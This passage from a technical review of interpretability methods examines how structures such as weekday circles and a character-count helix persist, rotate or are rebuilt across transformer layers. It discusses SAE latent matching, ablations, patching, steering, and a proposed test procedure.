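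If drift switches latents off, converting every layer to common coordinates should keep them on across more layers. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned-lens translators of Belrose and colleagues. They translated the activations before encoding and inverted the translation after decoding. They report results for Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M.

Contrary to their expectation, latents were active at fewer layers over many tokens, and the variance ratio fell to 37–41%. On single tokens, the ratio rose.

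Part of that rise may be arithmetic, because the single-token ratio is divided by the latent's variance over many tokens. If that variance falls from 60% to 40% of the total, the single-token ratio rises by half even when nothing changes on single tokens. But the heatmaps for an example prompt also showed a modest increase in spread, so the rise is probably not all arithmetic.

Both changes could arise because, without translation, the same direction may mean different things at different depths. A latent could then respond to weekdays at layer 3 and to something unrelated at layer 15. Over many tokens it would look like a multi-layer latent, even though no single token activated it at both layers. Translation would separate the two meanings, which lowers the first ratio, and keep genuine features active across more layers, which raises the second. If this is right, drift is real and the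 original 54–88% overstated how much the layers share. Checking it would require comparing the texts that activate a latent at early and late layers.

The experiment can't determine how much drift there is, because the lens is trained on the model's predictions. It may leave a rotated weekday circle uncorrected, so the circle would still use different latents after translation. Because the lens tends to skip ahead, it could also activate a late-layer latent before the model has computed the corresponding feature. A map fitted to the activations themselves, such as a Procrustes rotation, would be better for measuring drift.

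### Matching latents by direction

With a separate SAE at each layer, the latents come in no particular order, and latent 12 at layer 5 has nothing to do with latent 12 at layer 6. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, treat the two dictionaries as versions of one list in different orders. Their method, SAE Match, looks for the one-to-one pairing π that minimises

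Σ ‖dᵢ − d′_π(i)‖²,

where the dᵢ are the decoder vectors at one layer and the d′ⱼ those at the other. Every vector appears exactly once, so the lengths add a constant, and the best pairing is the one with the largest sum of dot products. A standard assignment algorithm finds it without running the model on any text. The full method also compares encoder weights and biases, but the decoder alone works about as well.

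The pairing with the highest total similarity can separate a latent from its closest match. Suppose latent A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with the two latents of the next layer, and latent B has cosines of 0.8 and 0.1 with the same two, in the same order. Pairing A with its closest match gives a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, while the other pairing gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so SAE Match chooses the second.

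Latents also need comparable scales. In the SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues used, a latent becomes active only above a learned threshold θ, and the thresholds grow with depth as the stream does. "Parameter folding" divides each latent's encoder weights and bias by θ, multiplies its decoder vector by θ, and sets the threshold to 1. The SAE's output stays the same, but the decoder vectors now reflect the sizes of the features. For decoder vectors of unit length, the matching then maximises

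Σ θᵢ θ′_π(i) cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i)),

which favours pairs of similar size and gives latents with high thresholds more influence.

A language model compared written descriptions of the matched latents in Gemma 2 2B and rated the matches higher with folding. It judged almost no pairs to have the same meaning in the earliest layers, but more after layer 10. Similarity declined gradually from starting layers 10, 12 and 20, and remained significant for about five layers. Chaining the matches between neighbouring layers worked over short distances but got worse over longer ones.

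The failure in early layers may partly come from differences in sparsity between the SAEs. Those for the first five layers averaged between 59 and 141 active latents per token, and choosing SAEs with more similar averages improved the results.

Balagansky and colleagues also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the activation before the layer, reordered the latents to follow the matches, and decoded them with the next layer's dictionary. After layer 10, this reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. But decoding with the original layer's own dictionary, as though the skipped layer did nothing, worked about as well after layer 10 and better in the lower layers. So the test mainly shows that later layers change the residual stream only a little.

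*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) drops the one-to-one rule and matches each latent to the decoder vector with the highest cosine, so several latents can share a match. This method mapped layer 14 to layer 15 better than the permutation did.

Their main use for the method is to trace where a latent comes from. For a latent in the stream after a given layer, they find the best match in the stream before the layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output:

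| Match in the earlier stream | Match in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| strong | weak | passed on ("translated") |
| strong | strong | modified by the layer ("processed") |
| weak | strong | created by the layer ("newborn") |
| weak | weak | unexplained |

Passed-on latents resemble a structure that persists, and newborn latents resemble one that the model rebuilds. To rotate a circle into a perpendicular plane, a layer has to write a copy there, so the late latents would match the layer's output but not the earlier stream. The method would label them newborn, even though the layer computed them from the old circle.

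In Gemma 2 2B, Laptev and colleagues checked which of a latent's matches were active on the same token and compared the results with these similarities. The most common result was that no match was active. After layer 18, more latents had an active match only in the earlier stream and fewer had one only in the MLP output, which suggests that late layers create fewer new features. The same latent could give different results on different tokens.

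They also removed the matched latents during a run. Removing the closest match switched off the later latent more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, so the cosine carries some causal information. When a latent had active matches in both the stream and the layer's output, switching it off usually required removing all of them.

Even if each match in a long chain is plausible, the latents at its two ends may represent different things. Laptev and colleagues traced a layer-12 latent for mentions of London back through the model and arrived at latents for fashion. This might explain an earlier finding that strengthening the London latent made the model write about fashion and exhibitions.

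### Matching latents by when they fire

Direction-based matching loses a circle that moves to a new plane. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, instead compared latents by their activity. They ran GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens and computed four scores for every pair of latents in neighbouring layers:

- Correlation: how closely the two activation strengths rise and fall together.
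- Jaccard similarity: how often both fire, as a share of the times that at least one does.
- Sufficiency: how often the later latent fires when the earlier one does.
- Necessity: how often the earlier latent fires when the later one does.

None of these scores changes if a layer rotates the residual stream and the SAE's latents rotate with it. Balcells and colleagues also tried cosine similarity between decoder vectors, but the early results were unpromising.

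They counted latents as the same when their correlation was at least 0.95, and found that more than half appeared or disappeared at each layer, with the share reaching 80% in the later layers. Laptev and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about late layers, but they studied a different model and used a much looser test, which checked only whether the matched latents were active together.

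The high turnover may be due as much to the SAEs as to the model. SAEs vary so much with the random seed that many features could also seem to disappear between two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds. Interpreting the turnover between layers requires that comparison as a baseline.

Balcells and colleagues checked whether the next layer's SAE had merely missed the features. They looked along the features' old directions in the part of that layer's activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. They found no sign of the features and concluded that these probably no longer existed, perhaps because they had split or merged. But a feature that had rotated would also be absent from its old direction, so this check doesn't rule out rotation.

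Checking which latents are necessary or sufficient for another to fire can reveal links between more than two latents. A layer-2 latent for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer-1 latents also fired, one for the Baltic region and one for names connected with Estonia, so it resembled an AND gate. Other latents resembled OR gates. Some general latents were linked to more specialised ones in the next layer, such as a latent for "evidence" in general that led to one for evidence in court.

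In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) argue against using decoder vectors to match latents in distant layers, because each SAE learns its vectors from a different distribution of activations. They represent a latent by the tokens on which it fires most strongly, weighted by strength. To compare two latents, they take one layer's activations at both sets of tokens. The distance between the latents is the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set of points into the other. In their tests, this was more accurate than decoder matching for both neighbouring and distant layers.

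A latent for Monday at layer 5 and another at layer 20 would get a distance near zero, even if their decoder vectors point in different directions. The latents don't have to fire on the same sentences, only on similar ones. But as with a crosscoder, such a match can't show whether the model moved the feature or computed it again.

### When the update matters more than the match

All these methods link latents in pairs, whereas a layer often combines what is already in the stream with something it adds. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for triples:

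state latent s + update latent u → target latent t.

In Pythia-160M, s comes from the stream after layer 7, u from the MLP output of layer 8, and t from the stream after layer 8, each with its own SAE. They ranked the triples by

(E[t | s, u] − E[t | s] − E[t | u] + E[t]) / SD(t),

where E[t | s, u] is the average activation of t when both s and u are active. The score is zero if the effects of s and u simply add up. They then removed u from the MLP output on tokens where s and u were both active, and called a transition strong if t changed by at least two of its standard deviations. That can be a fairly modest change. A latent that is active on 1% of tokens with a strength of 10 has a standard deviation of about 1, so two standard deviations are a fifth of its usual strength.

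Of 262,735 triples, 38,125 were strong. In 88.0% of the strong triples, the target latent had a decoder cosine below 0.7 with both the state latent and the update latent, and in 62.1% both cosines were below 0.4. When the update and target latents had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70% of the triples were strong, compared with 14.5% overall. A high cosine is therefore a good sign of a direct link, but searching for high cosines misses most of the strong triples in this set.

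The result was weaker in Gemma-3-4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples between layers 21 and 22. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of the strong transitions and below 0.4 in 18.9%. Ranking triples by the cosine between update and target recovered 68% of the strong transitions, while ranking them by the cosine between state and target recovered 14%.

These percentages don't show how often cosine matching misses a feature that persists. The search favours triples in which the MLP changes the target, so it leaves out latents that merely pass through the layer. The main test removes only u, which shows that the update matters when s is present but not that s is needed. A smaller test removed s in 4,096 pairs, and the update latent changed strongly in 92% of them. The study covers one pair of layers in each model and doesn't include updates from attention.

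The late weekday circle that the MLP writes can depend on the early one even if their decoder vectors have low cosine similarity. Low similarity alone therefore doesn't show that the two circles are unrelated.

### One circle, two sets of latents

One-to-one matching assumes that both dictionaries divide a structure among their latents in the same way. A circle is represented by several latents, and SAEs at two layers may divide it differently even if the circle doesn't change.

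Suppose the early SAE has one latent for each day, pointing at that day's corner of the heptagon. The late SAE has seven latents too, but each points halfway between two neighbouring days and fires on both. On Monday, the Sunday–Monday and Monday–Tuesday latents are equally active, and their sum points exactly at Monday. Both dictionaries reconstruct the circle perfectly, but the late one uses two active latents for each day instead of one.

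Comparing the early Monday latent with the late Monday–Tuesday latent gives these scores (the correlation assumes that weekdays are rare in the text):

| Measure | Circle in the same plane | Circle moved to a perpendicular plane |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | 0.90 | 0 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sufficiency | 1 | 1 |
| Necessity | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a correlation cutoff of 0.95, all seven latents seem to disappear and seven new ones seem to replace them, although the circle hasn't moved. Decoder matching finds high cosines, but Monday has two equally good partners, and matching it to either one makes the circle appear to have turned by 26°. Only sufficiency gives a sensible description, in which each late latent is an OR of two days.

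Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features have no one-to-one match. Even training dictionaries to correspond doesn't remove the problem. Kaneko and colleagues propose sparse-to-sparse feature learning, which starts from dictionaries that predict the next layer's activations. It then retrains them from the last layer back to the first, so that each layer's active latents predict those of the next.

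On the same four models, a latent's five strongest connections then made up 49–55% of the total. But when Kaneko and colleagues followed latents through GPT-2 Large, only some kept a clear successor. A latent for positive evaluations kept one from layer 14 to layer 17, but a latent for speech split into separate latents for what was said and who said it. Other latents merged.

High scores from such training should also be compared with a baseline. Across eight models, a layer's encoder inputs predicted the next layer's with an average R² of 0.587. Assuming the residual stream didn't change gave 0.323, so a good part of the agreement comes from the residual connection. The rest partly reflects the training, which rewards dictionaries for agreeing.

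A category simplex may suit one-to-one matching better, since each corner can have its own latent. But matching fails if one dictionary has a single latent for birds and the other has separate latents for songbirds and seabirds. Neither of these fires on the same inputs as the bird latent, so the bird corner has no one-to-one match even though it still exists.

Rebuilding the centroids from each dictionary's whole group of weekday latents, as with a crosscoder, avoids these problems. In the example, the planes then coincide and all the distances agree. But when the labels are known in advance, the original centroids allow the same comparison without a dictionary or its reconstruction errors. Matching dictionaries is more useful for finding structures that nobody has thought to label.

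## Interventions: testing whether a later structure depends on an earlier one

Weekday rings in two layers can match perfectly just because the model computed both from the same token. To rule this out, a researcher can intervene by changing only the early activation, letting the model finish its run, and checking whether the later ring changes.

### Removing the circle

Suppose we want to know whether the ring at layer 20 came from the ring at layer 5. Let the columns of Q be two perpendicular unit vectors spanning the early ring's plane, and let μ be the average of the seven centroids. Ablation replaces each activation h at layer 5 with

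h − QQᵀ(h − μ),

which moves every day to the centre of the ring and leaves everything outside the plane alone. The researcher then recomputes the centroids at layer 20. If the ring has gone, it depended on the early one. If it is back at full size, later layers built it from something else, and a smaller ring suggests a mixture.

A ring that reappears after this ablation is hard to interpret, because measured weekday centroids usually span six dimensions and the ablation removes only two. If the centroids form a regular simplex, the other four dimensions contain two more rings, one with the days in steps of two and one with the days in steps of three, and either ring still identifies the day. A few layers could recover the calendar ring from the steps-of-two ring by doubling its angle twice. This turns 2θ into 8θ, which is the same angle as θ when θ is a multiple of one seventh of a turn.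 Removing all six dimensions prevents this, but if the ring then disappears, it could have depended on any of the six.

The token position matters too. Attention reads only from the current token and earlier ones, and in "On Monday, she missed her train." nothing before "Monday" reveals the day. If the ring is ablated at "Monday" and returns there in a later layer, it must therefore come from traces of the day that the ablation left at that token. If the ring is ablated at the full stop, later attention heads can copy the day again from "Monday".

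Models may also have backup components that do little in a normal run but take over when the main one fails. If the ring returns after ablation, a backup may have produced it, even though the ring in the normal run came from layer 5. Comparing what each block writes in the normal and ablated runs helps detect this, since a backup writes the ring only in the ablated run.

A later ring may also disappear even if it doesn't depend on the earlier one. Removing the earlier ring moves each day's activation to the ring's centre, where no day usually sits, so later layers receive an input unlike those they were trained on and may malfunction for that reason alone. Removing a random plane, with the activations moved equally far, gives some idea of how much damage to expect.

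### Replacing Monday with Thursday

A swap avoids the empty centre. In every Monday prompt, the researcher adds

QQᵀ(c_Thu − c_Mon)

to the activation at layer 5, where c_Mon and c_Thu are the centroids. Within the plane, the activation now sits where Thursday's usually do. Let y_Mon and y_Thu be the normal centroids at layer 20, and let y′ be the average there after the swap, all projected onto the late ring's plane. The late ring's response is

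t = (y′ − y_Mon) · (y_Thu − y_Mon) / ‖y_Thu − y_Mon‖².

The value t is 1 if the late activation moves all the way to Thursday and 0 if it stays at Monday. If 60% of the late ring comes from the early one and the layers in between respond linearly, t is 0.6.

A value of 1 shows that the later structure depends on the earlier one, but not that the shape survived. If a layer used the early ring to compute one with the days in a different order, the swap would still move Monday to Thursday's place in the new order. We can call the result a rotation only if the distances between days also match.

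After the edit, the plane encodes "Thursday" while the rest of the activation still encodes "Monday", a combination that no real prompt produces. Later layers may follow the unaltered part, and t would then underestimate how much the early ring normally contributes.

Swaps can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) cites warnings that patching (transplanting activations between runs) can have illusory effects. For example, activations may vary with the day along a direction a that no later layer reads, but be the same for every day along a direction b that later layers do read, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. If Monday and Thursday are 2 apart along a, patching between them along v = (a + b)/√2 adds √2 · v = a + b. The output changes because the patch moves the activation along b, which a real change of day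 never does. This risk is greatest when a researcher trains a direction for its effect on the output. Differences between centroids are safer because they cannot include a direction that doesn't vary with the day.

### Splitting the later activation into parts

The residual stream is a sum, so each centroid at layer 20 equals the centroid at layer 5 plus the average output of every attention and MLP block in between. After subtracting the means over days, let yₖ be day k's late centroid and pₖ the contribution of one part. That part's share of the late structure is

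Σ pₖ · yₖ / Σ ‖yₖ‖², summed over the seven days.

The shares of the early activation and the later blocks add up to 1. If a ring stays exactly where it was, the early share is 1. If it moves to a perpendicular plane, the early share is 0 and the later share is 1. If it turns by 30°, the early share is 0.87 and the later share is 0.13. Shares can also be negative. If the later blocks shrink the ring to half its size, the early share is 2 and the later share is −1.

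This shows which blocks wrote the late ring but not what they read. Rotation into a perpendicular plane and rebuilding both give the later blocks a share of 1. Combining the decomposition with a swap separates them:

| Main source of the late ring | The late ring moves with the swap | The late ring stays at Monday |
|---|---|---|
| The residual connection | it persists | later layers reversed the swap |
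| Later blocks | it rotates, or they computed it from the early ring | it is rebuilt |

Droste and colleagues applied the same logic on a smaller scale by removing one latent and checking whether another changed. Most experiments on weekday rings have instead checked the model's answer after an intervention, so they provide only indirect evidence about a later ring.

### Patching the circle in calendar arithmetic

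In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles that represent weekdays and months in language models, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Without intervention, Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of the 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

The researchers fitted a circular probe at the token for the day or month. They then changed the activation so that its position on the circle was the ideal point for a different day or month, rather than copying an activation from another prompt. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, because the model might also use other subspaces in "backup" circuits. Each weekday prompt had six alternatives and each month prompt had 11, which gave 294 weekday patches and 1,584 month patches.

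In early layers, changing the circle alone shifted the answer nearly as much as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. It usually worked better than replacing only the top five principal components. That difference is consistent with the concern about backups, since the remaining components could still contain the original day.

The researchers measured the effect by subtracting the target answer's logit from the original answer's. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference was −2.58, or odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the target. At layer 5, they also varied the patch's angle across 100 values and its radius from zero to twice the normal radius. The answer depended mainly on the angle.

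These patches show that the circle is sufficient when the rest of the activation is uninformative. Testing whether the model needs the circle in a normal run would require an ablation.

The researchers had also found a weekday plane at layer 8 by grouping SAE latents. A probe in that plane scored −2.01 at layer 8 and −2.32 when they reused it at layer 6, so the same plane works at both layers, as expected if the circle persists or turns only slightly between them. The ordinary layer-8 probe did better than this one at layer 8 but had almost no effect at layer 6 (0.029). If the researchers had tried only the ordinary probe, they might have concluded that the circle had moved, which shows why a probe's failure at another layer is weak evidence of rotation.

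The patches stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token. Gupta and colleagues later found a similar shift in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering at the weekday token produced the intended answer about 70% of the time through layer 14, but never by layer 22. Steering at the final token did not work until layer 18 and reached 83% success by layer 31. An intervention at the weekday token in layer 20 could therefore leave the answer unchanged even if the ring at that token had mattered in earlier layers.

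### An answer computed without a circle

Engels and colleagues showed that the named day's position on the circle can determine the answer. Feucht and colleagues used several interventions to establish that, in the weekday sums described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B adds two ordinary numbers rather than turning that circle.

To locate the addition, they trained a matrix R of perpendicular unit vectors, with at most eight columns for weekdays and months. They then transplanted part of one prompt's activation h′ into another prompt's activation h,

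h + RRᵀ(h′ − h),

and trained R so that the model would give the answer implied by the transplanted variable. At the final token, just before the MLP of layer 18, transplanting either the named day or the number of days gave the expected answer over 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, the score for the named month fell by about 80 points, while transplants of the answer reached 100%. The MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs.

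A subspace trained for its effect can produce the illusion described above, but other tests support the result. When the researchers transplanted the sum from a month question into a plain addition prompt, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they produced different numbers, which would not happen if the model had already reduced the sum to a position on a 12-month circle.

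The addition also depends on very few neurons. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, whose outputs point into the subspace for the sum. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, one for each period of the number code, and the outputs within each group add up to a vector at the correct angle for its period.

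The case shows that the swap test can miss a change of representation between two layers. If every prompt asks for the day two days later, the answer ring has the same shape as the input ring, with each day moved two places round, or 103°. Replacing Monday with Thursday at an early layer should move the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. Judged by shape and dependence, the ring appears to have rotated. But at layer 18, the model holds a sum in a number code at the final token, and there is no weekday ring there. Only tests at the layers in between reveal this.

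Some of the evidence for the number code is less decisive. When Feucht and colleagues steered the sum with probes trained on addition, they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal radius. They think this means these features alone may not fully override later computation.

A failed patch may also mean that the chosen planes leave out something the later layers use. Todd and colleagues trained small additions to Llama's weights to bring the month and number circles at layer 18 closer to perfect circles, without training on the answers. Accuracy on month questions, including some with very large offsets, rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. But when they transplanted only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy was 37.3%, no better than with a random subspace of the same size. They recovered most of the gain by transplanting the 16 directions in which the two models differed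 most.

### Steering at layer 2 and at layer 28

Swaps move an activation from one day to another. Steering can also stop in between, and the effect then depends strongly on depth.

Gupta and colleagues drew a smooth closed curve through the seven weekday centroids at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and moved the weekday token's activation along it in equal increments. They used neutral sentences and measured the effect at the final full stop. The model's output and late activations hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, so the response looked like a staircase. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response. When the researchers steered at layer 2 and measured the effect at successive layers from 3 to 31, the steps in the response grew sharper with depth.

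They also computed the Jacobian of the layer-28 activation with respect to the layer-2 activation at 56 angles and 17 distances from the ring's centre. The Jacobian's overall size had seven minima, one at each day of the week. The regions of low sensitivity around these minima extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel, which gives the paper its title.

The size of the effect depends on the direction of movement. The figures below compare sensitivity between the days with sensitivity at the days, on the ring itself:

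| Model | All directions | Along the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.12 times | 3.71 times |
| Mistral-7B | 1.30 times | 6.68 times |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 times | 1.34 times |

In GPT-2 XL, the pattern is weak and appears only along the ring. In Llama, part of the pattern comes from the logits of the weekday names, but a smaller sevenfold pattern remained after the researchers removed those tokens from the output.

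Low sensitivity could mean that nothing important happens near a day, so Gupta and colleagues also looked for content that might fill the gaps between days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours, as if the ring represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the shifts, but the largest shift for clock times was 6.3°, about a seventh of the smallest gap between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. About 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane.

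A causal test supported the same conclusion. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering up to halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steps of the same length along the difference between "late" and "early", with the component along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents the time of day at that token, but not as a position on the ring.

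Neither uncertain wording nor natural text filled the gaps. For the natural text, the researchers took 32,799 web excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six in turn. This let them separate the shift common to all seven days from movement around the ring.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate where real activations lie, and that a concept with only seven values is especially likely to look discrete.

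The staircase matters for any test between layers. As a simple model, suppose that an early angle θ, measured from Monday, produces the late angle

θ − (c/7) sin 7θ.

The slope is 1 − c at each day and 1 + c halfway between days. Matching Llama's ratio of 3.71 requires a c of about 0.58. A small nudge at Monday then moves the late ring only 0.42 times as far, while moving the activation all the way to Tuesday moves the late ring exactly one day. The late ring depends fully on the early one, but measuring the derivative at the days makes that dependence look less than half as strong. Whole-day swaps are therefore a better test than small nudges, and the averaged Jacobian between two layers may understate how much of a ring survives.

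#### Smooth steering near the output

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, had described the same ring differently. They gave Llama 3.1 8B weekday sums, averaged its layer 28 activations by correct answer, and fitted a curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's output probabilities, where most of the probability goes to the correct day and much of the rest to its neighbours. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between the activations.

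Steering along the activation curve in 50 steps moved probability smoothly from one day to the next, while steering in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. For weekdays, outputs along the curve stayed closer to those the model produces naturally, with an average distance of 0.34, compared with 0.93 for the straight line. The researchers also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a smooth series of natural outputs. The path they found followed the weekday ring better than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42).

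Wurgaft and colleagues found an advantage to following the curve for months, letters, ages, and grids that the model learned from the prompt, as well as for weekdays. They also found it in a small network that predicts video frames. The fitted curve is therefore a good guide to steering, at least close to the output.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to depth. On the arithmetic prompts of Wurgaft and colleagues, they too found a smooth response at layer 28 and a staircase at layer 2. A change to the activation at a late layer affects the logits fairly directly, whereas an early change passes through many layers that can amplify or suppress it. However, this comparison changes the token as well as the layer, from the weekday to the place where the answer appears, so depth may not explain all of the difference. The growth of the steps from layer 3 to layer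 31 is cleaner evidence for depth, because the steering stayed at the same token and layer.

A comparison of centroids could score the two rings as nearly identical because both have the seven days in calendar order, but it doesn't test the space between the days. Halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday on the late ring, the model divides its probability between neighbouring days. The corresponding point on the early ring is a threshold where a small step has a large effect.

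### A rotation traced to attention weights

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues traced a rotation to particular weights. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit.

The researchers started from ten of the 10 million latents in a weakly causal crosscoder. These ten trace a curve for the character count, each responding to a different range. At layer 2, six principal components captured 95% of the variation between the average activations for counts from 1 to 150, and the curve looks like a helix in the first three. Removing this six-dimensional subspace at one early layer hurt predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. The researchers also replaced the average activation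 for one count with that for another within the subspace, altering three neighbouring layers and the last two tokens together. This changed whether the model broke the line.

A second curve represents the line width at the line-break tokens. Certain attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compare the two. A head decides where to attend by computing

(W_Q x) · (W_K z),

where x is the activation at the current token, z is the activation at an earlier one, and W_Q and W_K are the head's weights. In a simplified version, count i sits at angle φi on a circle and width k at angle φk. If the weights turn the count by an extra φε, the score is proportional to

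cos φ(i + ε − k),

which peaks when k = i + ε, or in other words when ε characters remain. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break whenever the line is nearly full, whatever its width. A count stored along a single direction couldn't do this, because multiplying two such numbers gives a score that keeps rising and has no peak.

The weights fit this account. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for each count and each width and compared them before and after applying the weights. In the residual stream, the probes matched best at equal values, with cosines of only about 0.25. Inside a boundary head, the probe for each count best matched the probe for a slightly larger width, with cosines close to 1. A random head in the same layer showed almost none of this pattern. Several boundary heads use different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes distances from the end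 of the line that a single head would confuse, such as 5 and 17 characters.

The model does perform this rotation, but the rotation does not carry a structure from layer to layer. It aligns two different quantities at two different tokens, inside one head's comparison, and does not move either curve in the residual stream. The evidence for the rotation comes from probes and attention weights, not from the crosscoder's decoder vectors, although the crosscoder's latents helped the researchers find the heads.

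The same study gives the clearest example of a curved structure that can be broken down into a sum of simpler parts. Five important attention heads in the model's first layer each write almost along a single line, and only their sum forms the curve. Predicting the count from this sum gave an R² of 0.93, which rose to 0.97 with 11 heads from the first two layers. The second layer's heads use both the first layer's estimate and the lengths of individual tokens. The resulting curve is therefore partly carried forward from the first layer and partly written by the second, and some of what the second layer writes depends on the first layer's estimate.

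#### What open models confirm

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the search in the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The stronger models had a smooth curve ordered by character count, and three principal components captured 94–98% of the variation between counts. The curve was much less clear in GPT-2. Size didn't explain the difference, since Pythia-410M predicted 64% of line breaks correctly and the larger GPT-2 XL predicted only 20%.

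A linear probe for the count already reached an R² of 0.985 after layer 1 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in the open models the best layer was never among the first two. It was layer 5 in Llama-3.1-8B (R² = 0.79) and layer 11 in Gemma-2-9B (0.87). T-Tech describes these probes as correlational, so they show where the count can be decoded but not whether the models use it.

Todd and colleagues tested the curve's causal role in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three dimensions that contain the curve at layer 5 sharply increased line-break errors at every width they tested, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. Together, the two studies confirm that the curve exists in several open models and that it plays a causal role in one. Their experiments covered the curve but not the boundary heads, so they don't show whether the rotation found in Claude 3.5 Haiku also occurs in other models.

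Replacing the curve worked less well than removing it. Todd and colleagues trained Llama to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, and its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. When they transplanted only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Transplanting activations from later layers recovered much more of the improvement.

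## A procedure for one structure and two layers

Suppose a researcher has found a weekday circle at layers 5 and 20 of a language model, both times at the day's token. No published study seems to have put one circle through all the tests needed to tell whether it persisted, rotated or was rebuilt. Published studies have used the main parts of the procedure below separately, but nobody has validated the combination.

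### Prompts that differ only in the day

Twenty sentence templates, each filled with the seven days of the week, give 140 prompts, as in the study by Gupta and colleagues, and so 140 activations per layer. Only the day changes within a template, so fewer prompts are needed. If the scatter is 0.23 ring radii, as it was in natural text after removing the shared shift, 20 templates give an error of about 0.23/√20 = 0.05 radii in each centroid. Unrelated sentences, with a scatter of 0.65 radii, would need about eight times as many prompts to reach the same error.

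The templates should meet a few conditions:

- They vary in grammar and topic, so that the circle doesn't depend on one phrase such as "On Monday".
- The words before the day suit all seven days. "The weekend began on" doesn't.
- Each day's name is a single token and never the first token of the prompt. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, found that in three of their five models the first token had the largest activation in every text, whatever the text said.

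Ten templates are for fitting and ten are for testing. The split has to be by template, because if the Monday version of a sentence is in one half and the Tuesday version is in the other, a quirk of that sentence affects both halves.

The split also provides a noise ceiling. If the layer-5 planes from the two halves differ by 20°, a 20° difference between layers 5 and 20 is not evidence that the plane moved.

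Matching removes only the effect of context that all the days share. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in five others that stressed, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. The words' representations shifted differently, and no single direction explained more than 15% of the variation in these shifts. Weekdays may be unusual in moving together, so anyone studying another concept should measure the variation that remains after subtracting the shared shift.

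### Preprocessing

**Centring** subtracts the average over the seven days, separately for each template and layer. In a balanced design this gives the same centroids as subtracting one overall mean, but it also makes individual activations from different sentences comparable.

**Outlier dimensions.** Gabriel and colleagues found that two principal components accounted for 98–99.8% of the variance in the middle layers of four transformers. An outlier coordinate cancels out in the matched design if it has the same value for all seven days. One check is to drop the few coordinates that vary most between days and repeat the analysis. Reporting both versions is better than deleting outliers by default, because an outlier may contribute to the circle.

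**Choosing the plane.** The procedure defines the plane using the leading principal components of the seven centroids, not of all the activations. When Gupta and colleagues added clock times to their prompts, the first component mostly tracked the hour, and the weekday circle was in the second and third. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, the first component of the SAE reconstructions was usually an "intensity" direction, and the circle was again in the next two.

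The plane should be computed from the fitting templates alone. Gabriel and colleagues at first computed principal components from all their texts, including the test texts, which inflated accuracy by 0.007 to 0.019. The inflation could be larger with seven centroids. Reducing the dimensions beforehand could also remove a small weekday circle if the components are computed on general text. Wurgaft and colleagues kept 64 components, which they computed on prompts about the task itself.

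**Scale.** Divide each centroid table by its norm before comparing shapes, but report the change in size separately. With X and Y as the centred tables before this division, the best scale for a rotated copy of X is

c = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / ‖X‖²,

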